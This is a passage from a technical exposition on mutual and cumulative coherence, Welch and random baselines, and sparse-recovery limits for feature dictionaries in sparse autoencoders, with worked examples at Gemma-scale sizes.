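The maximum behaves differently because it depends on the most extreme pair. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, proved that μ for random directions approaches 2√(ln n / d) when n and d are large and ln n is small compared with d. They write n for the dimension, which is d here, and p for the number of vectors, which is n here.

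For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, this first approximation gives 0.139. Cai and Jiang also derive the limiting distribution of the maximum, which is more accurate at finite sizes. Its median is

μ_random ≈ √(1 − exp(−(4 ln n − ln ln n − 2.49)/d))

This gives 0.130, and 90% of random dictionaries should have a maximum between 0.125 and 0.139. At 0.130, the closest pair among 2.1 billion is about 82.5° apart.

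The table compares the reference values for three dictionary sizes in 2,304 dimensions. It shows root-mean-square rather than mean-square cosines so that all three columns are on the same scale.

| Number of directions | Welch value (lowest possible root-mean-square cosine) | Root-mean-square cosine, random | Typical largest cosine, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,608 | 0.0147 | 0.0208 | 0.112 |
| 65,536 | 0.0205 | 0.0208 | 0.130 |
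| 1,048,576 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 | 0.147 |

As the dictionary grows, the lowest possible root-mean-square cosine rises until it almost equals that of random directions. The largest cosine between random directions stays six to eight times the Welch bound.

### Reading a measured value

At high load, a mean square near the floor is not evidence of learned structure. With 65,536 directions, a random dictionary is only 3.6% above the floor, so a perfect tight frame could improve on it by no more than that. Borobia and colleagues also call near-floor geometry generic in their title. We therefore can't infer anything about a dictionary's training from a report that it comes "within 4% of the Welch bound" if the figure refers to the mean square.

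A maximum near the Welch value of 0.0205 would be surprising, because random directions of this size have a largest cosine of about 0.13, more than six times higher, and no ETF exists at this size. A μ of 0.03 would mean that something had pushed apart even the closest of the 2.1 billion pairs. By the same formula, only about one random dictionary in a thousand would contain a pair with an absolute cosine above 0.15, so a pair at 0.3 needs an explanation other than chance, such as related features or one feature split between two latents.

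A mean square well above 1/d means that the directions cover the space unevenly. One way to express the excess is to divide 1 by the mean square, which gives the number of dimensions in which random directions would have the same value. For example, a mean square of 0.0008 gives 1,250, so a dictionary with that value in a 2,304-dimensional layer overlaps on average as if it had little more than half of the layer's dimensions available. The cause could be a component that all the directions share or a concentration in a smaller subspace, and the singular values can help to tell which.

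Random directions also provide a baseline for the whole distribution of pairwise cosines. With 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, about 1.6% of pairs (35 million) have an absolute cosine above 0.05, but only about 3,200 pairs exceed 0.1. Comparing a trained dictionary's histogram with these counts can reveal an excess of close pairs.

### Reporting the bound and the baseline

Every reported overlap should come with the Welch bound and a random baseline, both computed for the same number of dimensions and the same number of directions, counted after removing any dead or duplicate columns. If a third of the 65,536 columns are dead, both reference values must use the remaining 43,691. Removing the dead columns lowers the load from 28 to 19 and widens the gap between the Welch floor and the random mean square from 3.5% to 5.3%.

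The formula 1/d is accurate enough to replace a simulation for the mean square. For the maximum and the histogram, it is safer to generate a random matrix, scale its columns to unit length and run the same code on it as on the real dictionary. This also tests the code, because at the realistic size the random matrix's mean square should be within about 0.01% of 1/d. A larger discrepancy suggests a mistake in the scaling or in the treatment of the diagonal. Unit-length columns cannot give a result below the Welch bound, so such a result usually means that some columns are all zero or too short.

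A small sample of directions can have a much lower floor than the dictionary it comes from. Any one of the random sets of 1,024 active features that Miller and colleagues used could be orthogonal in 2,304 dimensions, so its own floor is zero. But the average over many random sets estimates the mean squared overlap among all the active features, so the floor for that larger group applies to the average. If all 65,536 features were active, the sum of squared overlaps within a set, counting each pair once, would have to average at least 219, compared with 227 for random directions. The reference values for a sampled measurement should therefore use the number of directions in the group being sampled.

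## Cumulative coherence and the number of features that can be active at once

A tied reading picks up interference from every active feature, so its worst error depends on how much one direction overlaps with several others in total. Mutual coherence covers only the closest pair. Tropp therefore introduced cumulative coherence, the largest total absolute overlap between one direction and any k others:

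μ₁(k) = max_i max_S Σ_{j∈S} |w_i·w_j|

Here S runs over all sets of k directions that leave out w_i. If k other features are active with values between −1 and 1, the interference in any tied reading is at most μ₁(k). The function μ₁ is also called the Babel function. *Sparse Bayesian Learning via Stepwise Regression* (2021) traces this name to the Tower of Babel, likening similarity between dictionary entries, which the function measures, to speaking the same language.

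For k = 1, cumulative coherence equals mutual coherence, μ₁(1) = μ. For larger k, no term in the sum exceeds μ, so μ₁(k) ≤ kμ. In an ETF every term equals μ, so μ₁(k) = kμ.

### Computing the Babel function

μ₁(k) can be computed without searching through every set of k directions. The worst set for direction i contains the k other directions whose entries in row i of the Gram matrix are largest in absolute value. The calculation therefore takes absolute values, drops the diagonal, sorts each row from largest to smallest and forms running totals. μ₁(k) is the largest k-th total in any row.

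In the pentagon, every sorted row is 0.809, 0.809, 0.309, 0.309. The running totals are μ₁(1) = 0.809, μ₁(2) = 1.618, μ₁(3) = 1.927 and μ₁(4) = 2.236, whereas 4μ is 3.236.

For 65,536 directions, the blockwise pass that finds μ can also keep the 128 largest entries of each row. These take about 34 megabytes and give μ₁(k) for every k up to 128. Saving every row's running totals as well as their maximum is worthwhile, because a few unusual directions can determine the maximum.

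### A dictionary with one close pair

Suppose a dictionary contains the 16 coordinate axes of a 16-dimensional space and a second orthonormal basis whose vectors have every coordinate equal to 1/4 or −1/4, such as the columns of a 16 × 16 Hadamard matrix divided by 4. Every cosine between the two bases is 1/4 or −1/4, so μ = 0.25. Adding a 17th dimension and the direction 0.35e₁ + 0.937e₁₇, where e₁ and e₁₇ are the first and last axes, gives a dictionary of 33 directions in 17 dimensions. The new direction has a cosine of 0.35 with e₁ and at most 0.09 with any other direction in the dictionary.

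| k | kμ and μ₁(k) before the addition | kμ after | μ₁(k) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 2.10 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 5.60 | 4.10 |

The close pair adds 0.10 to μ₁(k) at every k, but it adds 0.10k to kμ, as if every direction had k close neighbours.

Tropp gives a more extreme case, an infinite sequence of directions in which the cosine between the i-th and j-th is β^|i−j|. Each direction is close to only a few neighbours, so μ₁(k) stays below 2β/(1 − β) for every k, while kμ = kβ grows without limit.

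### Guarantees for sparse recovery

The classical theorems give conditions under which two algorithms, orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) and basis pursuit, can recover x exactly from W and the activation vector h = Wx, when x has at most k nonzero feature values. OMP repeatedly picks the direction with the largest absolute inner product with the part of h still unexplained, then refits the values of all the directions picked so far by least squares. Basis pursuit chooses the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce h exactly.

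Tropp proved that both recover every such x if

μ₁(k) + μ₁(k − 1) < 1

The reason is easiest to see for OMP. Suppose k features are active and the strongest has a value of size M. The other k − 1 can reduce the size of its reading by at most Mμ₁(k − 1), so its reading has size at least M − Mμ₁(k − 1). The reading of an inactive feature has size at most Mμ₁(k). When μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1, the strongest feature's reading is larger than any inactive feature's, so OMP picks an active feature. After the refit, the unexplained part of h is still a weighted sum of the same k directions, so the argument applies again at the next step. The unexplained part is also perpendicular to every direction already picked, so OMP never picks one twice and finishes within k steps.

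Under the condition, basis pursuit recovers the true solution. The least-squares approximation of an inactive direction by the k active ones has weights whose absolute values sum to at most μ₁(k)/(1 − μ₁(k − 1)), which is below 1. Any other solution must use at least one inactive direction. Replacing each inactive direction with its approximation gives the true solution and lowers the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, so the other solution cannot have the smallest sum.

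Because μ₁(k) + μ₁(k − 1) is at most (2k − 1)μ, a simpler condition is also sufficient:

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Donoho and Elad had already proved this rule for basis pursuit in general dictionaries, and Tropp extended it to OMP. In the 33-direction dictionary above, the rule gives k < 1.93, which guarantees recovery of only one active feature. The Babel function gives μ₁(2) + μ₁(1) = 0.95, which guarantees recovery of two, the same number as without the close pair. The difference is larger for Tropp's infinite sequence with β = 1/5, where the rule based on μ guarantees recovery of at most two active directions and the Babel function guarantees recovery of any finite number.

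However, a single pair of features with an absolute cosine of 0.5 or more still reduces the Babel function guarantee to one active feature. Since μ₁(1) equals μ and μ₁(2) is at least μ, their sum is at least 2μ, which is at least 1 when such a pair exists.

The simpler rule also cannot be relaxed for all dictionaries. For the three directions at 120°, μ = 1/2 and the rule guarantees recovery of only one active feature. If the first two features are both active at value 1, then h = w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, and both algorithms return a value of −1 for the third feature. The ReLU readout identifies the two active features correctly because its outputs cannot be negative. The classical theorems allow values of either sign, so their limits on the number of active features can be lower than necessary for nonnegative features.

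Real activations are not exact sums of k directions. Tropp also shows that if μ₁(k) ≤ 1/3, the error of OMP's k-term approximation to any vector is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest error possible with k terms. At k = 10 this factor is 7.8, so the bound is a weak guarantee in practice.

### Readouts that make a single pass

Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed a simpler method, a tied encoder that computes Wᵀh once and keeps the k largest readings. They proved that it finds the right active features if

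kμ ≤ x_min/(2x_max)

where x_min and x_max are the smallest and largest active values. With equal values the limit is almost the same as the classical one, but if the strongest feature is five times as strong as the weakest, the guaranteed k falls to about a fifth. Interference from the strong feature can then exceed the whole signal of the weak one. OMP avoids this problem by finding strong features first and removing their contribution. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, make the same contrast when they argue for an encoder that works in several steps.

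These theorems give sufficient conditions, so a dictionary can fail them and still work. In August 2026, Ivanitskiy and colleagues published an exact limit for a simpler task. Every feature is either off (0) or on (1), and the readout is tied and followed by a ReLU:

ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The output must be positive for every active feature and zero for every other feature, with the same offsets b for all inputs. We want to find the largest k for which this works for every set of at most k active features.

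The answer comes from looking at one feature at a time. When feature i is off, its reading is highest if the k features with the largest positive cosines to w_i are on. When feature i is on, its reading is lowest if the k − 1 features with the most negative cosines are also on. The offset b_i must bring the first reading down to zero or below and leave the second above zero. For unit-length directions, such an offset exists exactly when

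(sum of the k largest positive cosines in row i) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative cosines in row i, taken as absolute values) < 1

If a row has too few cosines of one sign, zeros fill the remaining places. The readout works for every set of at most k features if and only if every row passes this test. When they all do, setting b_i to minus the first sum suffices. The test only requires sorting the positive and negative entries of each row separately. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the corresponding exact condition for general sparse recovery is hard to verify for a given matrix.

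The 120° directions pass the test at k = 2. Both cosines in each row are −1/2, so the first sum is zero and the second is 1/2. At k = 3 the second sum reaches 1 and the test fails, as it must for three directions that sum to zero.

The first sum in the test is at most μ₁(k) and the second is at most μ₁(k − 1). Any dictionary that meets the classical condition therefore also passes the signed test, and one pass of the ReLU readout is enough to find which on/off features are active.

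### How close the Babel function comes to the exact limit

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also bound the exact limit using a number, k′, that depends only on the Babel function. It is the largest k for which μ₁(k − 1) < 1. Equivalently, it is the largest k for which the Gram matrix of any k features is strictly diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The exact limit lies between k′/2, rounded down, and k′.

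For the lower end, let m be k′/2 rounded down. The signed test at k = m adds up at most m positive and m − 1 negative cosines from one row. These are at most 2m − 1 different entries, which is no more than k′ − 1, so their total is below 1. For the upper end, the k − 1 largest absolute cosines in a row contain at most k − 1 of each sign, so the signed test includes at least as much overlap as μ₁(k − 1).

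The signs of the cosines determine where in this range a dictionary falls. If no cosine is positive, as with the 120° directions, the limit is k′. Real ETFs with more than d + 1 directions are at the lower end. Their k′ is 1/μ rounded up, and their exact limit is k′/2 rounded down. This is because at most one row of such an ETF's Gram matrix can have a strong majority of one sign, so some row has enough positive and negative cosines to produce the worst case. The classical rule gives the same whole number, so it is exact for these ETFs with the tied ReLU readout.

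For matrices with independent standard normal entries, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove bounds instead of an exact value. If n ≥ d ≥ 100, then with a probability of at least 90%,

½√(d/ln(40n²)) ≤ k′ ≤ (3/2)√(5d)

with the left side rounded down and the right side rounded up. The worst-case limit therefore grows no faster than the square root of the dimension.

### Fifty directions in 25 dimensions

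For example, a real ETF with 50 directions in 25 dimensions has mutual coherence equal to the Welch bound, √(25/(25 × 49)) = 1/7. Each active feature therefore adds ±1/7 of its activation to the readout of every other feature.

With seven features, each overlaps with the other six by a total of 6/7, so diagonal dominance holds. With eight, the total reaches 1 and dominance fails, so k′ = 7. The theorem then gives a worst-case limit of three active features.

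With three features active, an inactive feature has a reading of at most 3/7 and an active one has a reading of at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so any threshold from 3/7 up to, but not including, 5/7 separates them. With four active, an inactive feature can reach 4/7 and an active one can fall to 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, so no threshold works for every input. Both extremes occur if the 50 vectors sum to zero, because each vector then has 21 positive and 28 negative cosines with the others. An inactive feature needs only four positive cosines to reach 4/7, and an active one needs only three negative cosines to fall to it.

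Ivanitskiy and colleagues also give an example of an input with six features on, twice the worst-case limit, for which a threshold of 6/7 picks out the right six. That threshold doesn't work for every input. If only two features with a cosine of −1/7 were on, each would have a reading of exactly 6/7, and the threshold would set both to zero.

### A dictionary of realistic size

For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the classical rule gives the following limits.

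| Dictionary | μ | Guaranteed number of active features |
|---|---|---|
| Welch value attained | 0.0205 | 24 |
| Random directions | 0.130 | 4 |
| One pair with cosine 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

No real dictionary of this size attains the Welch value, so even 24 is optimistic. Using the Babel function instead of μ cannot raise the limit above 24. At least one row of the Gram matrix has squared cosines that sum to n/d − 1 or more. For k below √(n − 1), which is about 256 here, the sum of the k largest absolute cosines in such a row is smallest when all its cosines have equal absolute value. So μ₁(k) is at least k times the Welch value in every dictionary, and μ₁(25) + μ₁(24) is at least 49 × 0.02046, which is just above 1.

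The same inequality limits the tied ReLU readout. Since μ₁(k′ − 1) must be below 1, k′ cannot exceed 49. In 2,304 dimensions, no choice of 65,536 unit directions and offsets lets this readout recover every set of 50 active on/off features.

For random directions, the Babel function raises the guaranteed number of active features only from four to five, based on a normal approximation to the cosines that gives μ₁(4) ≈ 0.42 and μ₁(5) ≈ 0.52. The same approximation gives about 11 for k′ and about five for the exact limit of the tied ReLU readout. At this size, the theorem for Gaussian matrices only bounds k′ between 4 and 161, which is much less informative than computing the row sums.

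If an otherwise random dictionary contains one pair with a cosine of 0.9, the exact limit falls to one. A typical row's most positive and most negative other cosines are about 0.09 and −0.09, so the signed test at k = 2 gives about 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 1.08, which is too high. But this affects only the two features in the pair. Each row has its own offset, so the test can be run separately for each feature. Reporting the distribution of these individual limits would show that the limit for the other 65,534 features is still about five active at once.

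### Implications for sparse autoencoders

SAEs typically use more active latents than these guarantees allow. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists six SAEs with about 65,000 latents each from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. The six come from three layers of Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions according to Vafaii and colleagues. They average from 38 to about 121 active latents per token, so all six exceed the ceiling of 24, and five exceed 49. Even a perfect ETF would need about 5,200 dimensions for the classical rule to guarantee 38 active features among 65,536, and about 30,800 for 121.

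Some SAEs are sparser. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used SAEs trained on Gemma 3 models, with 16,384 latents and 10 to 20 active at a time. But with random directions, a layer would need about 12,300 dimensions for the guarantee to cover even 10 active features at that dictionary size, more than twice as many as the largest of those models has.

An SAE that fails the classical test at k = 60 is therefore no worse in this respect than any other dictionary of its size. The tied-readout limit of 49 is stronger evidence, because beyond it some sets of features must be misread. But that limit applies to on/off features and a tied readout, while most SAEs have graded activations and a separate encoder. The worst case also requires the active features to be those that overlap most with a particular direction, with the least favourable signs, and this combination may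 never occur in real text. According to work by Tropp, described in *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015), basis pursuit often succeeds at much larger k on typical inputs.

Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the guarantees with trained SAEs that had 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions. Each decoder column had only a few nonzero entries, in fixed positions. This structure gives an upper bound on μ₁(k), which Mendoza-Smith substituted into Tropp's condition. Every trained SAE failed the resulting test, although both OMP and the trained encoders still reconstructed the activations. The SAEs had to fail, because they used at least 16 active latents and no dictionary of this size can meet Tropp's condition for more than 12.

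The successful reconstructions do not show that the SAEs found the right features. Mendoza-Smith could measure only how closely the weighted sums matched the activations, and different sets of features may match them equally well. The guarantees are meant to rule out that possibility.

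## What coherence does not settle about capacity

A layer's "capacity" can mean the number of directions that fit into it with little overlap, or the number of features that can be active at once and still be read correctly. The second number also depends on the readout and on which inputs it must handle. Coherence measures how closely the directions are packed, but it only partly determines how many features can be read, and estimates based on it are often too low.

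### How many directions fit

Suppose all absolute cosines must stay below some value μ. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a standard argument that uses vectors whose coordinates are 1/√d or −1/√d with random signs. Two such vectors have an absolute cosine above μ with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). Adding this up over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives an expected number of offending pairs below 1 as long as

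n ≤ exp(dμ²/4)

so at least one choice of signs has no offending pair. In 2,304 dimensions with μ = 0.2, this allows about 10 billion directions, and doubling the dimensions squares the number. At a fixed overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d.

Small pairwise overlaps guarantee little about sums of directions. With μ just under 0.2, the classical rule guarantees recovery of only three active features, even with billions of directions. Even tiny overlaps can add up to complete cancellation. For example, 2,305 unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular simplex in 2,304 dimensions have pairwise cosines of only −0.0004, but they sum to zero, like the three vectors at 120°.

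Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that come up in discussions of capacity, and several of them do not count readable features. The load n/d only counts directions. Another is a score for each feature, which Elhage and colleagues call feature dimensionality. For unit-length directions it is

C_i = 1 / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

where the sum includes j = i. The score is 1 for a direction perpendicular to all the others and 2/5 for each direction of the pentagon. The scores add up to at most d, so they describe how features share the dimensions, but they do not specify a readout or its accuracy.

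Information-theoretic capacity measures how many activation vectors can be told apart at a given precision. If each of 2,304 coordinates has 256 distinguishable levels, the layer can carry 18,432 bits. Specifying which 100 of 65,536 features are active takes only about 1,075 bits, so precision is unlikely to be the main constraint. Computational capacity concerns which new features a network can compute from the stored ones. Shi and colleagues describe work by Adler and Shavit in which computing certain families of features takes more width than storing them.

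### One linear map for every input

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs to represent n features, each with a value between −1 and 1. They require one fixed linear readout to recover every value to within ε on any input with at most k active features. For a fixed ε, they prove that a width of order k² log n is sufficient and that a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary when k is small compared with n.

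The upper bound comes directly from coherence. If every absolute cosine is below ε/k, then k active features cause a total interference below k × ε/k = ε in any tied reading. The random-sign vectors have this coherence with probability at least 1 − δ when

d ≥ 2k²(2 ln n + ln(1/δ))/ε²

With 65,536 features, an error limit of 1/2 and a failure probability of 0.01, the guarantee requires about 214k² dimensions for k active features. It therefore covers only three active features in a layer with 2,304 dimensions, and covering ten would require about 21,400 dimensions.

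The lower bound needs a different argument, because a separate readout might work even when a tied one fails. The argument uses the matrix VᵀW, which has rank at most d and whose entries are the inner products of each readout vector with each feature direction.

1. Suppose a row of VᵀW has 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. At least k of them have the same sign. Setting those k features to 1 and all others to 0 causes an interference above ε, so the readout fails.
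2. A theorem by Alon implies that an r × r matrix with diagonal entries near 1 and all other entries below ε/k has rank at least of order (k²/log k) log r. If d is smaller than this, every set of r features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
3. Draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between each interfering pair. Every set of r points then contains a line. By Turán's theorem, such a graph has at least n²/(2r) − n/2 lines, so at least one row of VᵀW has n/(2r) − 1/2 or more large entries.
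4. For r = n/(4k + 1), this number is 2k, and the readout fails by step 1. A working readout therefore needs a width of at least the order in step 2.

Adding an offset and a ReLU does not improve the scaling. If the ReLU output is positive exactly when a feature is on, then some threshold on the linear reading also separates on from off, and Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for such thresholds. The proof does not specify the constant, so it gives no maximum number of active features for 2,304 dimensions. The proof restricts only the products v_i·w_j, so the feature directions can overlap heavily if the readout vectors compensate.

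### Sparse optimisation and restricted isometry

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for each input, and this greatly reduces the width it needs. A width of order k log(n/k) is enough to recover every set of k feature values exactly, provided that W has the restricted isometry property, which means that W nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector. Kümmerle and Mixon (2026), in *Explicit restricted isometries*, credit the idea to Candès and Tao. The restricted isometry constant δ_k is the smallest δ for which

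(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

holds for every x with at most k nonzero entries. Equivalently, the Gram matrix of any k feature directions has all its eigenvalues between 1 − δ_k and 1 + δ_k. For two unit directions the eigenvalues are 1 plus and minus their absolute cosine, so δ₂ = μ.

If δ_2k is below 1, two different inputs with k active features each cannot produce the same activation vector, because their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and W cannot map it to zero. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a result by Candès that guarantees recovery by basis pursuit under the stronger condition δ_2k < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 and limits the error if the activations are noisy.

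Random matrices of sufficient width have the property with high probability, but checking whether a particular matrix has it is NP-hard in general (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). A practical partial test for a trained dictionary is to draw k columns at random and compute the eigenvalues of their Gram matrix. For 100 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the eigenvalues should lie between about 0.63 and 1.46. An eigenvalue near zero means that some combination of those features almost cancels. This test can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out, because it covers only a tiny share of the possible sets of columns.

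### Why coherence stops at about √d

Coherence provides an easy upper bound on δ_k. By Gershgorin's theorem, every eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is within a certain distance of one of the diagonal entries, namely the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. For unit directions this gives

δ_k ≤ μ₁(k − 1) ≤ (k − 1)μ

When n is much larger than d, the Welch bound keeps μ at about 1/√d or higher, so (k − 1)μ reaches 1 by about k = √d. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, even a coherence equal to the Welch value would establish δ_2k < 0.414 for at most 10 active features. The typical coherence of random directions, 0.130, would establish it for only two.

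Gershgorin's theorem allows for the case where all overlaps reinforce one another, but overlaps with mixed signs largely cancel. For a 100 × 100 Gram matrix whose off-diagonal entries are all 0.0205 or −0.0205, the theorem guarantees only that the eigenvalues are within 2.03 of 1. If the signs are random, the eigenvalues are typically within about 0.41 of 1. *The road to deterministic matrices with the restricted isometry property* (2012) notes that ETFs are the best possible dictionaries for the Gershgorin argument, but that this argument cannot show whether they have the restricted isometry property at larger k.

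Low coherence is compatible with either outcome. Random matrices can have the restricted isometry property for k of order d/log(n/k), even though their coherence is well above the Welch value. Kümmerle and Mixon report that dictionaries designed for minimal coherence often contain linearly dependent sets of only about √d directions. Some weighted sum of the directions in such a set is zero. Moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two different inputs with the same activation vector, so no readout can distinguish them. A dictionary with lower coherence can therefore have a lower worst-case limit on the number of active features.

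In November 2026, Kümmerle and Mixon showed that the √d limit comes from Gershgorin's theorem and does not apply to every method that ignores signs. They proved that when n is much larger than d, bounds based only on absolute overlaps can work only for k up to order d^(2/3), and they constructed a dictionary that comes close to this limit. The best earlier explicit constructions had improved on the exponent 1/2 by less than one ten-millionth.

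Their construction has higher coherence than the Welch bound requires. It allows some overlaps of order d^(−1/3) and keeps the rest at order d^(−2/3), with the larger overlaps arranged so that no small set of directions contains many of them. Ignoring constants, the two sizes would be about 0.08 and 0.006 in 2,304 dimensions, compared with a Welch value of 0.02. For 65,536 directions in that space, their inequality implies that no bound based only on absolute overlaps can establish δ_2k < 0.414 for more than 28 active features.

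### Typical inputs

Typical interference is far below the worst case because overlaps with mixed signs partly cancel. With random directions in 2,304 dimensions and 22 active features of value 1, the interference in a tied reading has a standard deviation of about √(k/d) = 0.098, while the worst-case limit kμ is 2.86.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a guarantee for a given dictionary and random inputs. Each feature is on independently with probability p, and the readout is tied and followed by a ReLU with suitable offsets. For unit-length directions, it finds exactly the active features with probability at least 1 − δ if

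p‖W‖² ≤ 1/(8 ln(2n/δ)) − μ/6

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. The proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent terms is likely to be from its average. The left side of the condition limits the variance of the interference, and μ limits the contribution of any one feature. For a tight frame ‖W‖² = n/d, and the average active count is k = pn, so the condition becomes

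k ≤ d (1/(8 ln(2n/δ)) − μ/6)

If μ is much smaller than 1/ln n, the layer can have on the order of d/ln n active features, compared with about √d in the worst case.

In September 2026, Vompa proved a similar result with the randomness in the dictionary. The set of active features is fixed, and the feature directions are random and independent of the feature values. Without noise, all tied readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

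d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

For ε = 1/2, this is the tight-frame condition of Ivanitskiy and colleagues without the coherence term. Feature values can range from −1 to 1, but weak features are harder to detect. If the weakest active feature is half as strong as the strongest, ε must fall from 1/2 to 1/4 for a threshold to separate active from inactive features, which quadruples the required width.

Neither result covers a trained network whose related features tend to be active together. The theorem for random inputs assumes independent features, and Vompa's result assumes that the directions do not depend on which features are active. Overlap in a trained network could be more harmful than these results suggest if features that often occur together have similar directions, or less harmful if the network has separated those directions.

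### Numbers for a realistic dictionary

The table applies these results to on/off features in a dictionary of 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions. The failure probability is 0.01 in every row except the last, where the formula does not include one.

| Basis of the estimate | Dictionary | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues | Tight frame with coherence 0.0205 | about 10 on average |
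| Same theorem | Random directions, coherence 0.130 | no guarantee |
| Vompa's theorem | Random directions | 17 |
| Normal approximation, threshold 1/2 | Random directions | about 22 |
| Asymptotic formula d/(8 ln n) | Random directions | 26 |

The theorem for random inputs gives no guarantee at this size unless μ is below 0.046, and 65,536 random directions would need about 19,000 dimensions to meet that condition. Its constants are also loose. With coherence at the Welch value, the worst-case rule guarantees recovery of any 24 active features, while the theorem guarantees recovery only for random sets of 10. The theorem guarantees more than the worst-case rule only above about 8,000 dimensions.

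The normal approximation treats the interference as normally distributed. With 22 active features, a threshold of 1/2 is 5.1 standard deviations from zero, so the chance of any error among 65,536 readings is about 1%. Vompa tested a similar approximation on random dictionaries of up to 4,096 directions, with 40,000 trials per setting, and found that it became accurate as failures became rare.

The figure of 26 follows from a formula by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*. In the limit where both k and n grow, they find sharp thresholds for the width at which errors disappear. For reading single features with a cut-off of 1/2, their formula gives d ≈ 8k ln n. At finite sizes the change is gradual, and the normal approximation gives about an 8% chance of at least one error with 26 active features.

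A cut-off above 1/2 works better, because far more inactive features could exceed 1/2 than active ones could fall below it. Raising the cut-off to about 0.6 increases the normal estimate from 22 to about 29 active features. Li and colleagues find a larger gain for readouts that detect pairs of active features. When k is very small compared with n, choosing the best cut-off reduces the required width to a quarter.

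Typical-case estimates are also lower than the active counts in the six Gemma Scope SAEs. With random directions, on/off features and a cut-off of 1/2, a tied readout would wrongly mark about three inactive features as active when 38 features are active, and about 950 when 121 are. The SAEs do not meet these assumptions, so their error rates could be very different.

Vompa also compared a standard one-pass SAE with SAEs that refine their estimates over several steps, all with at most 32 active latents. On the vision model CLIP, the share of variance explained rose from 0.70 to 0.76 with either of two multi-step methods. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the one-pass SAE already explained 0.999 of the variance. There, one multi-step method, matching pursuit, reduced the damage to the model's predictions by more than half, but 16 steps of the other method increased it. Here too, better reconstruction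 does not prove that an SAE has found the right features.

### Which measurement supports which guarantee

The table gives the width that suffices for k active features out of n, leaving out constants and treating the error limit and failure probability as fixed.

| Readout | Inputs covered | Sufficient width | Measurement that certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every set of k features, values from −1 to 1 | k² log n | μ or μ₁(k) if tied; row sums of VᵀW if separate |
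| Tied, with offset and ReLU | Every set of k on/off features | k² log n | Signed sums in the rows of WᵀW |
| Basis pursuit | Every set of k features, any values | k log(n/k) | δ_2k, which is infeasible to compute in general; μ certifies it only up to about √d active features |
| Tied, with offset and ReLU | Independent on/off features, k active on average | k log n, for a nearly tight frame with low μ | Largest singular value of W, together with μ |
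| Tied linear map | One fixed set of k features, random directions | k log n | None for a given dictionary; comparison with a random baseline can only make the assumption plausible |

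## When features are read by other directions than they are written in

A network writes feature i along the feature direction w_i. A neuron in the next layer, a linear probe or an SAE encoder may read the feature with a different vector v_i, and the interference then depends on VᵀW instead of WᵀW.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose writing directions are far from perpendicular. Suppose these directions are w₁ = (1, 0) for "cat" and w₂ = (0.8, 0.6) for "happy", so their cosine is 0.8. If only "happy" is active, at value 1, a tied readout gives "cat" a reading of 0.8. The probes v₁ = (1, −4/3) and v₂ = (0, 5/3) recover both values exactly. Each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's writing direction and has an inner product of 1 with its own, so VᵀW is the identity matrix.

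However, both probes have length 5/3, so random noise in the activations disturbs their readings 5/3 times as much as it would disturb a tied reading. In general, a probe v_i that responds with 1 to a unit-length w_i has a length of 1 divided by the cosine between v_i and w_i. Here that cosine is 0.6.

Exact probes exist whenever the writing directions are linearly independent, which is impossible if n exceeds d. In that case, VᵀW cannot equal the n × n identity because its rank is at most d, so some interference remains with any linear readout.

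### Nearly parallel directions that are still readable

Strong correlation between writing directions does not prevent accurate reading even when n is much larger than d. To prove this, Garg and colleagues start from n unit vectors c_i with low coherence. They add one shared vector to all the writing directions and a different shared vector to all the probes:

w_i = c_i + λa, v_i = c_i + λb

Here a and b are unit vectors nearly perpendicular to each other and to every c_i. The shared parts almost vanish in the product v_i·w_j, which leaves approximately c_i·c_j. But two writing directions have a cosine of about λ²/(1 + λ²), and so do two probes. With λ = 3, both cosines are about 0.9, while a feature's own probe and writing direction have a cosine of only about 0.1. One linear readout still recovers any k active features to within a fixed error when the width is of order k² log n.

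The proof allows for small overlaps between the shared vectors and the c_i, which multiplies the sufficient width by 256 at λ = 3. Two extra dimensions are enough to avoid this increase, because v_i·w_j equals c_i·c_j exactly if a and b each have their own axis.

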